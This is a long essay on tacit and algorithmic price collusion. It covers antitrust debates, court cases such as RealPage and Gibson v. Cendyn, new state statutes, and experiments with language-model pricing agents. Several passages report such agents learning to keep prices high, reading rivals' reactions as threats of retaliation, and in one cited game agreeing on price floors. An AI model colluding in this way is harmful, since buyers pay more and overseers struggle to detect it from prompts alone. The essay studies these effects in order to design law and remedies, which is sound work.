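A lasting high price therefore requires each seller to pass up a gain, which Posner regarded as a choice. As a federal judge, he described it in contract terms in a 2002 opinion about corn syrup, with one seller making an offer and the others accepting it. Panner illustrates this with five sellers of identical goods, all with spare capacity. If one raises its price, the others can take its customers by keeping their prices unchanged, and it will have to back down. If they raise their prices too, the increase lasts, even though the sellers never discussed it.

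Posner thought a court could infer this from economic evidence. Posner (2015) lists several signs in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, another of his opinions. The leading firms may lose customers to smaller ones that undercut them, or their market shares may stay fixed for years. They may compete hard on everything except price. Customers may also be so sensitive to price that any one seller would gain by charging less, as a regret audit would find at 1.93.

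None of these signs shows whether the sellers talked. Posner did not mind this in 1969, because he wanted the law to cover sellers whether or not they had talked. In 2001 he still called it "a detail" whether a collusive scheme had left evidence of actual communications (quoted in Kaplow 2011, *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*). The remedy would be the ordinary penalties for price fixing. A seller that expects to pay more in damages and fines than it earns from the high price will lower the price without a judge having to decide by how much.

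Game theory has since supported part of each man's argument. Both 1.47 and 1.93 are equilibria of the repeated game, so Posner was right that the high price is not inevitable. But as Turner said, a seller that expects retaliation is rational to stay at 1.93.

### What Posner gave up

Posner defended this view for decades. In the corn syrup case he observed that the words of Section 1 were broad enough to cover a purely tacit agreement, although precedent required an express one. In 2013 Louis Kaplow, of Harvard, published a book that argued for a similar rule at much greater length. Harvard Law School's *Fixing Price Fixing* reports that Posner praised the book as likely to be recognised as "the definitive work on price fixing". Panner recounts that Posner nevertheless soon changed his mind and decided that Turner had been right.

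Posner stated this view as a judge in the text messaging case. Between 2005 and 2008, four American mobile carriers raised the price of a single text message to 20 cents, commonly from 5 cents, although their costs were falling. Customers sued, relying mainly on an email in which a T-Mobile executive called an increase "colusive". Posner ruled for the carriers because collusion is illegal only when it rests on an agreement, and the email did not show one. He wrote that Kaplow's contrary view is not the law, "and probably shouldn't be".

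His main reason was that a seller would not know how to comply. If the most profitable price is illegal whenever rivals charge it too, the seller might have to prove that its price covered only its costs and a reasonable return, and antitrust law would become public utility regulation. A newcomer that charged the going rate would also be a tacit colluder, so the rule could discourage firms from entering the markets that most need new competitors. Posner also raised the problem of "sleepers", the loyal customers who never shop around. Sellers may leave each other's sleepers alone for fear of retaliation, and a court would have to decide how vigorously the law required them to pursue these customers.

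This is almost the same as Turner's argument about remedy. Posner had also changed his view of the facts. Following Stigler, he had once doubted that high prices were likely without an express agreement, but in 2015 he wrote that tacit collusion "appears to be common". He still held that circumstantial evidence can prove an agreement, and his "probably" leaves a little room for doubt. But the opinion proposes no substitute for the penalties he had given up, and it does not revive Turner's plan to break up the firms. It would not help buyers who pay 1.93 because two sellers watch each other closely.

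Panner, who represented Verizon in the litigation, argues that the carriers were not colluding, even tacitly. For most of the period, T-Mobile charged 5 cents less per message than Sprint and seems to have gained few customers as a result. Each carrier could therefore raise its price profitably whether or not the others followed. If Panner is right, the case was a poor test of whether courts can deal with tacit collusion, and Posner's remarks about Kaplow carry less weight than their fame suggests.

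### Kaplow's case for judging the outcome

Buyers lose the same amount at a price of 1.93 whether the sellers met to agree on it or only watched each other's prices. The two cases are also the same in the theory of repeated games. Kaplow concludes that courts should ask directly whether sellers have coordinated to raise prices and treat communication as one kind of evidence among several.

Asking whether sellers communicated leads instead to what he calls a paradox of proof. Suppose one market has two sellers, identical goods and public prices, while another has ten sellers, varied goods and secret discounts. Prices are equally high in both. The two sellers hardly needed to talk, but the ten could not have kept prices high without talking, so a court that requires proof of communication will more readily convict the ten. Evidence that coordination is easy in a market should raise suspicion,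 but under this rule it helps to clear the sellers. Pricing agents that can coordinate without messages would make this problem worse.

Kaplow argues that heavy penalties change what is rational, in reply to Turner's complaint that the law would be ordering sellers to behave irrationally. In the two-seller market, suppose that a seller risks a fine in every round in which it keeps its price at 1.93, but none if it undercuts. With δ at 0.95, undercutting becomes more profitable once the fine averages more than about 10.5 a round. If the authorities catch one such round in four, each fine must exceed about 42. Nobody has ordered the seller to set any particular price, which is also Kaplow's reply to the objection that this is price regulation.

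Others object that a single monopolist may lawfully charge a monopoly price, so it is inconsistent to punish two sellers for doing so. Kaplow replies that this reasoning would make ordinary cartels legal too.

Posner's worry about compliance is harder to answer, because a seller fined for charging 1.93 still would not know whether 1.60 is safe. Kaplow would punish only coordination, which partly answers the worry. Sellers can also charge more than cost without coordinating, as they do at 1.47, and he would not punish them for it, so no seller would have to justify its price by its costs. He concedes that authorities will sometimes mistake competition for coordination, and that fear of such mistakes will discourage some good conduct. He would take that into account when setting the burden of proof. He argues that courts that look for coordinated prices will deter more harm and discourage less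 good conduct than courts that look for communication, if both punish equally often.

That should satisfy a legislator more than a pricing manager, who still cannot calculate 1.47 without a good estimate of demand. But the manager does know why the firm sets its prices as it does. Kaplow would let courts use a firm's internal records, which may show that it rejected a profitable price cut because it feared a price war. A firm can avoid creating such evidence by not rejecting price cuts for that reason, even if it does not know the competitive benchmark.

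### Forbidding a pricing rule instead of a price

Software may make the seller's reasons easier to find. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) defines collusion as a strategy of rewarding rivals for keeping their prices up and punishing them for cutting, rather than as the high price that results. Human managers hold this strategy in their heads, and Harrington thinks the law looks for communication because courts would make too many mistakes if they tried to infer the strategy from prices. A program's strategy is in its code, so he proposes banning certain pricing algorithms outright. An authority could prove a violation by reading the code, or by feeding the program data and watching what it charges. Harrington says it is still unclear whether this would be practical, and sets out a research programme to find out.

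The proposal directly addresses Turner's objection that an order must either tell a seller to ignore facts or name a price. An order stricter than a ban on punishment could require a program to pick its most profitable price on the assumption that the rival's latest price will not change. This order names no price, and to comply, the programmer only has to leave the rival's reaction out of the calculation. If both sellers start at 1.93 and obey, each charges 1.66 in the next round, then 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49, and they soon reach 1.47.

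The difficulty is checking compliance, because an auditor needs to know costs and demand to determine which price was the most profitable. Banning only punishment would be easier to enforce, but it would leave some high prices in place. Suppose a seller's program only matches its rival's price, and does so immediately. A rival that cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 then earns about 29 a round instead of 33.7, so it has no reason to cut, even though nobody has punished it. Software strengthens Turner's argument here, because he assumed that rivals would match a price cut immediately, and programs can do so. A ban on punishment would also miss high prices that arise without threats.

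An authority could go further and ban programs from using rivals' prices at all. That would end matching, but it would also stop a seller from lowering its price to meet a cheaper competitor, and it would not prevent identical programs from learning the same behavior at the same time.

Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, is more optimistic. The law cannot forbid human sellers to watch public prices, because buyers and competitors need those prices too. But pricing software can follow costs and demand without the features that make it collusive, so a court can order a firm to remove those features and still let it set its own prices. Sethi thinks this solves the problem of remedy that Turner could not solve, and that existing law could treat the use of collusive software as an agreement.

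To solve the problem of proof, Sethi proposes a test for each of three scenarios from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

| How the high price arises | Sethi's test |
|---|---|
| Firms separately program rules that reward high prices and punish low ones | Experts read the code |
| Learning programs discover such strategies for themselves | The court runs the program in a simulated market and sees whether it settles on reward and punishment |
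| Rivals leave their pricing to the same supplier's program | The court checks whether subscribers' average price rises with the number of subscribers |

Sethi claims that a ban on this basis would produce no error costs, meaning it would not deter useful conduct by mistake. That seems right, or nearly right, for rules written into a program's code. If a program contains an instruction to punish any price cut for ten rounds, buyers lose nothing when the firm deletes it. The other tests are less reliable. A simulation has to include some rival, and the result can depend on which rival is chosen. If subscribers' prices rise as more firms subscribe, the reason might be that the software predicts demand well, or that it spread while demand was growing.

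Language-model agents pose a further problem because nobody can read a pricing rule in the model's code. An authority would have to feed the agent data and watch its prices instead. Those prices depend so much on the agent's instructions that the test can clear the agent only with the instructions it had at the time.

### Whether "rational" excuses a rule chosen in advance

Turner excused a seller that responds sensibly to the facts it faces. Farrell distinguishes two responses that could both fit this description. A seller that cuts its price while a rival's lower price is still in force keeps some customers, so the cut makes sense whatever the rival believes. Punishing a rival for a price cut that is already over makes sense only if the rival expected the punishment, because the purpose is to deter. Turner's word "inevitably" fits the first response but not the second, since a seller can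 always choose not to punish a past price cut.

A programmer who writes a punishment for a rival's price cuts into the software chooses it in advance for its effect on the rival, and an expert can later read that choice in the code. The choice may be rational, but that doesn't excuse it, because joining a cartel is also rational if the penalties are low enough.

Programs that learn their own strategies are harder to judge. Harrington describes two managers who each install a learning program without understanding how it works or knowing that the other has done the same. Prices rise, and both managers are pleased and keep the software. Neither chose to punish a rival's price cuts, but both chose to keep a program whose behaviour they had not examined, and the case for excusing them weakens as testing becomes cheaper.

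### If algorithmic collusion is rare

All these proposals assume that the problem is common enough to justify a new rule, but sceptics doubt that it is. Farrell observes that models of repeated games assume each seller already knows what the others expect, and explain little about how sellers come to know it. If one seller punishes any price below 100 dollars and another any price below 101, the two can start a price war in the second round. Human sellers usually have to talk to avoid such accidental price wars, and many economists have long doubted that they often avoid them any other way.

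The experiments on software also leave room for doubt. Den Boer and his co-authors found Q-learning too slow to matter to a firm. Language models are much faster, but the prices they reach vary widely. Harrington himself leaves open how easily collusion would arise in markets as complicated as real ones.

A test for collusion has to be more accurate when collusion is rare. Suppose one pricing program in twenty is collusive, and a test catches 90 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of the innocent ones. About two-thirds of the programs it flags will then be innocent, and firms will have reason to avoid useful software. A ban limited to punishments that experts can identify by reading the code would make far fewer of these mistakes, but it would miss most of the programs that learn.

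## What competition law now forbids, and whom it can hold responsible

American competition law still follows Turner on high prices that nobody agreed to charge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so anyone who sues under it over a price has to show that the price came from an agreement. When software set the price, the outcome of the case depends mostly on whether the sellers dealt with one another, shared a software supplier, or did neither.

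### Why parallel prices are not enough

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount Film Distributing* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore asked the major distributors for first-run films, and they all refused. The Supreme Court held that such parallel behaviour can be evidence of an agreement but does not amount to one. Conscious parallelism, in which rivals knowingly act alike without an agreement, is legal.

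*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied this rule at the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers had sued regional phone companies that stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because the facts it alleged did not point to an agreement, and parallel conduct also fits "a wide swath of rational and competitive business strategy". This timing matters for pricing agents because the firms hold the agents' instructions, code and logs, and plaintiffs can normally demand them only after a judge has accepted the complaint.

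Price fixers risk up to ten years in prison and try to leave no record, so plaintiffs usually rely on plus factors, evidence beyond parallel conduct that lets a court infer an agreement. As Leslie (2025) explains in *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox*, some plus factors concern the market, such as few sellers, identical goods and obstacles to entry. Others concern what the firms did, such as raising prices while costs fell or taking a step that would have lost money unless rivals followed. No court has drawn up a complete list, and judges are supposed to weigh the factors together.

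Leslie argues that courts now misuse the most important one, market concentration, so that "the most likely conspiracies are the hardest to prove". Having few sellers makes a conspiracy easier to negotiate, police and hide, so courts long counted it against defendants. But a few sellers can also collude tacitly, which courts call interdependence. Many judges have come to treat interdependence as the natural explanation in concentrated markets, and they use it to discount the other evidence. The Ninth Circuit, for example, has held that a common motive to conspire "simply restates that a market is interdependent".

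This resembles Kaplow's paradox of proof. Unlike Kaplow, Leslie would keep the requirement of an agreement and have judges take circumstantial evidence of an agreement more seriously. Firms in concentrated markets still conspire, because talking lets them renegotiate prices and avoid misunderstandings.

The courts have a reasonable defence. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that interdependent pricing is undesirable but lawful, because a court could hardly write an order against it. Judges therefore have to distinguish it from conspiracy, and they cannot do so with evidence that is equally common in both, such as the motive to charge more that every seller has. Leslie's criticism is stronger where the evidence is hard to explain without a conspiracy, as with regular sales between competitors that keep their market shares fixed. Dismissing each clue because it proves nothing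 alone is also a mistake, since several weak clues can add up to a strong case.

Pricing software may make real conspiracies harder to prove. Suppose that a quarter of the concentrated markets that come before a court contain a conspiracy, and that a certain pattern of price rises appears in 90 percent of these markets and 10 percent of the rest. A market with the pattern then has a 75 percent chance of containing a conspiracy, which is enough to win a civil case. If agents that learn by themselves produce the same pattern in 45 percent of the markets without a conspiracy, the chance drops to 40 percent and the plaintiffs lose. Conspirators will be able to cite the experiments of Fish and colleagues in their defence.

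### Sellers who agree, and vendors that pool their data

Sellers who agree to fix prices break competition law even if they use software to do it. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, agreed with rival sellers to fix the prices of some posters. The sellers used pricing algorithms to carry out the agreement, and Topkins wrote code for this purpose. In 2015 he pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. Prosecutors needed no new legal theory to hold the people involved responsible, because they had agreed on prices first and used the software only to carry out the agreement.

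The case against RealPage, the largest American supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings, went further by targeting the vendor. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used landlords' confidential records, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to their competitors. It also used rivals' data to calculate a floor and a ceiling for each rent, and it could recommend a rent above the ceiling but not below the floor.

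To satisfy Section 1, the department pointed to the landlords' contracts with RealPage. It argued that these were agreements to share sensitive data and to use a product that both sides knew would align rents.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement names no rent. It restricts the data that go into the software and the features that act on them:

| Part of the product | What the settlement requires |
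|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No confidential data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Geography | Existing models may distinguish states but nothing smaller; future models trained on confidential data may not distinguish regions at all |
| Price limits | The software may go below the floor by the same percentage as it may go above the ceiling, and the landlord chooses the percentage |
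| Acceptance | Landlords may reject any recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting |
| Checking | A monitor for at least three years; the government may inspect the code |

One exception lets RealPage fill gaps in a new building's history with another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same substitute data for competing owners in one area. The department evidently worried that rivals would set similar prices if their software relied on the same estimate of demand, even if that estimate revealed no owner's confidential information.

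A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). It lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. The same court had already approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units according to Courthouse News. In June it entered a judgment requiring another landlord, LivCor, to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Renters brought separate lawsuits in Tennessee, where the court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords is still open. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*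 reports that a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date.

These cases show that authorities can act against both a vendor and its customers. But a settlement sets no precedent, so the theory that the contracts themselves broke Section 1 remains untested in the government's case. The settlement's terms also let the software use rents that landlords advertise publicly. Two landlords whose programs track each other's advertisements could therefore still keep rents high in the way the two sellers do.

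### Sellers that license the same product separately

Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip lost a similar case because their complaint did not allege that the hotels pooled their data. The hotels all licensed Cendyn's software, which recommends room prices at least daily and can upload them automatically. Cendyn advertised that clients accept its recommendations 90 percent of the time. The hotels adopted the software one by one over about a decade, starting in 2004.

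In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotel guests appealed to the Ninth Circuit. They dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's pricing software, and argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for it had together raised prices. The court accepted that a licence is an agreement but found that these licences did not restrain competition between hotels. Each hotel could ignore the software's recommendations, use other software or undercut its neighbours. The court compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what guests want. Hotels that hire the same firm may all charge more for a late check-out, but they have as much incentive as before to compete for guests.

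The comparison is less convincing for software that reacts to competitors' prices. A hotel cannot learn from research about guests how its neighbour will respond to a price cut. But if it knows that the neighbour's program matches cuts immediately, it loses much of its reason to make them.

The judges limited their ruling in footnotes. They said that their analysis might change if a vendor shared hotels' confidential data among them, and that hotels would break the law by agreeing with one another to follow recommendations, even non-binding ones. A 1960 decision by the same court supports the second point. It upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association whose members had agreed on a list of starting prices, although no dealer had to charge them.

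The judges also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it independently hands binding pricing decisions to another company. The answer could matter a great deal for AI agents, because a vendor that runs an agent on its own servers and changes a client's prices without asking comes close to this situation. A seller that runs its own agent does not, because it has delegated nothing outside the firm.

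In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), the American Antitrust Institute urged the full court to rehear *Gibson*. The court refused in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports. *Gibson* therefore binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California. The Supreme Court's refusal does not mean it agreed with the decision, and courts elsewhere may decide differently.

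### Agents that learn to price high by themselves

Now suppose the two sellers install separate agents, share no data and have no common supplier, and both agents settle on a price of 1.93. Even if both managers notice and are pleased, this is conscious parallelism, and a court cannot punish the sellers, their vendors or the developers of the models under Section 1.

The legal position would change if the agents exchanged messages. If agents working for real firms agreed on price floors, as those in Anthropic's pricing game did, the firms might argue in their defence that no human knew. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew what they were doing. Courts have also held companies liable for price fixing by employees who disobeyed instructions. An antitrust court could extend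 that reasoning to software, so deployers can't safely assume that they would escape liability.

The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power, because Section 5 of its founding act forbids "unfair methods of competition" without mentioning agreements. In the early 1980s it used this power against makers of a petrol additive whose separate practices, such as announcing price rises well in advance, helped them avoid competing. An appeals court overturned the order in 1984, holding that without an agreement the commission needs at least evidence of anticompetitive purpose, or the absence of any legitimate business reason for the conduct. This test may be easier to meet with pricing agents than it was with the additive makers, since an agent's owner writes its purpose down. An instruction to punish rivals that cut prices would be good evidence, unlike an instruction to maximise long-run profit,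 which was enough to bring high prices in the experiments.

### The new statutes

California passed the broadest American statute on pricing software, AB 325, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data, public or confidential, to influence a price. The statute makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce anyone into adopting its recommended price (text in GovBuddy, *AB 325*, 2025). The law therefore applies to vendors as well as sellers. A companion law raises the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and adds civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

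Two rival sellers whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm under this definition. That would not be enough to convict them, because the statute also requires a conspiracy or coercion. Businesses with "their own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected", according to the legislature's analysis, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. For this reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the statute probably forbids little that was legal before.

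The statute's rule about complaints may matter more. Plaintiffs under California's antitrust law now need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. More cases should therefore reach the stage at which plaintiffs can see the instructions and logs, though they still have to prove the conspiracy. At least one regulator, California's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, expected the statute to matter and wrote to companies in the gasoline market about it before it took effect, in *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025).

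New York's law, also from October 2025, applies only to residential rents, a contrast that Adams James, Ohana and Smith draw in *AB 325 and SB 763*. It is stricter where it applies. It targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting data on rents or supply from two or more landlords, processing them, and recommending rents or other terms. Companies may not use such software to facilitate an agreement between landlords not to compete, and landlords who use its recommendations to set rents can also be liable. The law covers people who act knowingly or with reckless disregard, so a landlord who avoids asking how the software works may still be liable. It does not cover a landlord whose own agent only reads competitors' advertisements.

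On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1776, which lets prosecutors sue a business for anticompetitive conduct it carries out alone, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026). The first draft would have banned unilateral restraints of trade without requiring monopoly power, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action* (2026). A prosecutor might have used that ban against one seller's program for punishing price cuts. The final version covers only monopolisation and attempted monopolisation, and requires substantial market power, according to Paul, Weiss' *Proposed Expansion of California's Cartwright Act Passes Senate*. The legislature also removed the right of private parties to sue.

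Many of the other state proposals in 2026 dealt with personalised pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge different buyers different prices. Maryland enacted restrictions on it (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Tracks State Competition Policy Trends in New York, California, Maryland*). Such rules don't prevent two sellers from both charging every buyer 1.93.

### Concerted practices in the European Union

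Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition and also "concerted practices". The EU's Court of Justice defines a concerted practice as firms knowingly cooperating instead of taking the risks of competition, without having reached an agreement. This requires some contact between the firms, directly or through others. A firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, as long as it decides by itself. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the Court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them.

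A Lithuanian case from 2016 shows how slight the contact can be. The operator of Eturas, a booking system that many travel agencies used, sent them a message that it would limit online discounts to 3 percent, then changed the software to do so. The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in, unless it objected publicly, told the authorities or produced other evidence against the presumption. An agency that never read the message would not be liable just because the operator had sent it. In the United States, silence after such a message would be one arguable plus factor.

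European law can also hold a firm liable for helping a cartel whose products it does not sell. In 2015 the Court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings and collected data for such a cartel. In a Latvian case a year later, the Court held that a firm can be liable for an independent contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A deployer that buys pricing as a service could meet the last condition.

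The European Commission applied these principles to software in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm as it would be for an employee, so it cannot excuse an illegal price by saying that a program chose it. Firms may feed public data into a program, but rivals that feed sensitive data into the same company's pricing tool may be colluding. These rules do not make it illegal for separate agents to learn to charge high prices without any contact.

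| Law | Who carries the duty | Separate agents that learn to price high |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Everyone who joins the agreement, including a vendor | Not covered |
| California AB 325 | Users and distributors of a shared algorithm | Not covered without conspiracy or coercion |
| New York's rent law | Landlords, and suppliers of coordinating software | Not covered if each uses only its own and public data |
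| California AB 1776 | A firm with substantial market power | Probably not covered, if courts continue to treat a high price alone as lawful |
| EU Article 101 | Firms that had contact, and outsiders that helped | Not covered without contact |

Two legal routes in Europe don't require proof that firms were in contact. The first is Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids dominant firms to charge unfair prices and can apply to several firms that are dominant together. Authorities seldom bring such cases, partly because they then have to decide what a fair price is. The second is a power that Germany's competition authority has had since 2023 to order changes in an industry if it studies the industry and finds that competition is seriously and persistently failing. Britain's authority has held a similar power for two decades. Neither authority has to prove that any firm broke the law, so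 this route may be the best fit for agents that act independently.

### Who should answer for an independent agent

A legislature that wanted to cover these agents would need to decide which party to hold responsible. It could choose the one that controls the agent's behaviour, the one best placed to notice the harm, the one that profits, or the one that could prevent the harm most cheaply. These are often different parties. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the last option famous in 1970 as a principle for assigning the costs of accidents.

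If responsibility follows control, it usually falls on the deployer, which chooses the agent, can switch it off, and writes or approves its instructions. Those instructions strongly affected prices in the experiments of Fish and colleagues. But some vendors write the instructions themselves and give the client little more than a screen of recommended prices, so the vendor has more control. The RealPage settlement gives some control back to landlords by making each one set its own price limits, which will also make it harder for them to blame the vendor later.

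The deployer is less well placed to notice the harm. It can see that its margin has grown, but it can't easily tell whether its rival's agent is competing. A platform operator sees every seller's prices and sales on its site and could notice that each price cut brings a response, though it doesn't know the sellers' costs. A vendor that supplies several competitors can also compare them. The developer knows least about the market, even though its model may make all the decisions.

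Deployers profit most directly, and a large enough penalty would cancel that gain. Vendors' fees and platforms' commissions may be tiny compared with the harm to buyers. If vendors and platforms had to pay for all that harm, they might withdraw useful products instead of making them safer. American antitrust law already creates this risk for a vendor that joins a conspiracy because, as Leslie notes, any one conspirator can owe three times the entire overcharge and cannot make the others contribute. Profit is also an imperfect measure of blame, since the model that raises prices does not always earn the most.

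A vendor can often prevent harm most cheaply. If a test in a simulated market costs $10,000, a vendor with 200 clients can run it once, while the clients would spend a total of $2 million testing the same product separately. But the test covers only the instructions and rivals that the vendor tried. If a client rewrites the instructions, the result may no longer hold, and then only the client can repeat the test cheaply.

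The deployer therefore seems the right party to bear the basic duty. It controls the agent in most cases, keeps the profit and is easy for a court to identify. A vendor should share the duty when it supplies competing deployers or writes their agents' instructions, because it then knows or controls things that no single client does. Platform operators could reasonably be held responsible for their own ranking rules and for reporting suspicious patterns. The case for making developers pay for high prices is weaker, though they could be required to let others test their models for behaviour that raises prices.

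How well liability works also depends on what the responsible party has to know. If a deployer is liable only when it knew that its agent was avoiding competition, managers will learn not to ask whether it is. New York's standard of reckless disregard reduces that temptation. A duty to test would reduce it further, but it would burden small shops that buy ordinary software and have no influence over market prices. Limiting the duty to firms above a certain size, or to vendors with many competing clients, would avoid most of that burden.

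### Rivals cannot simply agree on a remedy

The two sellers could not legally solve the problem by agreeing never to charge more than 1.47. Buyers would gain, but the sellers would be fixing prices. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an agreement among doctors on maximum fees was automatically illegal, without considering whether it had saved patients money. One reason for such a strict rule is that a maximum price can easily become the price that everyone charges.

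It would be risky for similar reasons if both sellers agreed to install the same cautious pricing program, or exchanged cost data to check each other's margins. Each seller can safely change its own agent, but then it bears the cost alone. Competitors may also jointly ask a legislature for a rule, since American law protects petitions to government. A vendor can publish a test and let each client decide separately whether to require it, as long as the clients make no deal with one another about the result.

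## Changing the agents: instructions, objectives and training

A firm can change the information its pricing agent receives, the agent's objective, or how a developer trains the underlying model. Changing the information is the smallest of these changes and requires no new model or instructions. An authority can also leave these choices to the firm and require the agent to pass a test.

### What the agent sees

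Fish and colleagues showed that the wording of an agent's instructions affects its prices. Bichler and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed how the model connects to the market. In their starting setup, the model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) received the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices, and set one price each round.

At the other extreme, the model received a summary of the average sales and profit at each price it had tried, with no information about the rival. It assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices, and a program drew prices from these for 50 rounds before consulting the model again.

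Bichler and colleagues tested the intermediate steps in the two-seller market described earlier, where buyers' surplus is 71.5 under competition and 32.7 under monopoly. Each row shows the average of five runs in which both sellers used the same configuration.

| Change from the starting configuration | Collusion index, on prices | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 33.7 |
| Probabilities instead of a single price | 1.07 | 31.8 |
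| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 | 49.6 |
| Summary instead of a list of rounds | 0.53 | 50.7 |
| Summary, and rival's price hidden | 0.31 | 59.2 |
| Summary, rival's price hidden, probabilities, 50 rounds between decisions | 0.14 | 66.1 |

Prices fell because the agents' information changed, since asking for probabilities did not lower them by itself. Hiding the rival's price was unreliable, with runs ranging from about 0.25 to 0.93, while the summary brought every run below the range of the starting configuration. Cutting the list to the last five rounds did not help (the index was 1.13), so the length of the history alone does not explain the high prices.

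A likely reason is that the summary omits the order of events. An agent reading a list of rounds can see that its rival cut prices after it did, and may conclude that undercutting is unprofitable. An agent reading a summary can see only that a price of 1.60 has earned more than 1.80. If the rival's price is also hidden, the agent can't identify a price cut to punish. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs also made only modest gains when they had no memory.

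The agents' notes fit this explanation. With the full list and visible rivals, 96 to 99 percent of the notes mentioned rivals' reactions, price wars, undercutting or similar matters, whether the agent gave one price or probabilities. With the summary and a hidden rival, 3 to 6 percent did. Notes don't reliably show what drives a model, but here they changed along with the prices.

The benefit is less certain when the other seller uses a different configuration. Bichler and colleagues also ran markets in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. When both sellers worked from summaries of their own results, buyers kept 95 percent of the available surplus. When one seller worked from the full list, buyers kept 39 percent, because the summary agent found that it could still sell at high prices and raised its price after its rival did. When the summary agent could also see the rival's price,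 it stayed at the top price or one step below, and buyers kept 2 percent. The 39 and 2 percent figures each come from a single run.

In those mixed runs, the summary agent earned 66 to 71 percent of the sellers' profit. So a firm may have a selfish reason to choose the configuration that is better for buyers, at least while its rival prices high. The firm also pays for fewer model calls if it consults the model only every 50 rounds. If both firms switch, however, their joint profit in the two-seller market falls from 67 to about 49.

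Every row of the table came from the same model with the same instruction to maximise long-run profit. An auditor who read only the prompt could not have told a market with an index of 0.97 from one with 0.14. An engineer could also undo a good result without changing the prompt, by replacing the summary with the full list to give the model more context. Bichler and colleagues therefore want firms to log the model version, the data the agent received, its memory, its recommended prices and any human overrides, as well as the prompt. They also want tests to vary the agent's rivals.

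### An objective that counts buyers

A deeper change is to give the agent a different goal. Suppose a seller maximises its own profit plus a weight w times buyers' surplus. With w = 0 it is an ordinary firm, and with w = 1 it gives a dollar of buyers' surplus the same weight as a dollar of its own profit.

Consider a very small price rise by the first seller, whose share of all potential buyers is s₁. Each of its customers pays that much more, so buyers' surplus falls at the rate q₁, the number of units the seller sells. (Customers who leave were almost indifferent, so their loss is negligible.) Under logit demand, the seller's sales fall at the rate q₁(1 − s₁)/μ. For each unit of price increase, the seller's objective therefore changes by

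q₁ − (p₁ − c) × q₁(1 − s₁)/μ − w × q₁

The first term is the extra revenue from customers who stay, the second is the profit lost on customers who leave, and the third is the weighted loss to buyers. At the best price these add up to zero. Dividing by q₁ and rearranging gives

p₁ = c + (1 − w) × μ/(1 − s₁)

This is the ordinary pricing rule with the margin multiplied by 1 − w. The agent doesn't have to estimate anyone's surplus, since it can use the formula a profit-maximising seller uses and shrink the result. With w = 0.5, μ = 0.25 and c = 1, the equilibria of the game played once are:

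| Per round, 100 potential buyers | Neither seller adopts w = 0.5 | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a seller that adopts it | – | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Price of a seller that does not | 1.47 | 1.40 | – |
| Profit of a seller that adopts it | – | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Profit of a seller that does not | 22.3 | 15.5 | – |
| Buyers' surplus | 71.5 | 83.6 | 93.5 |

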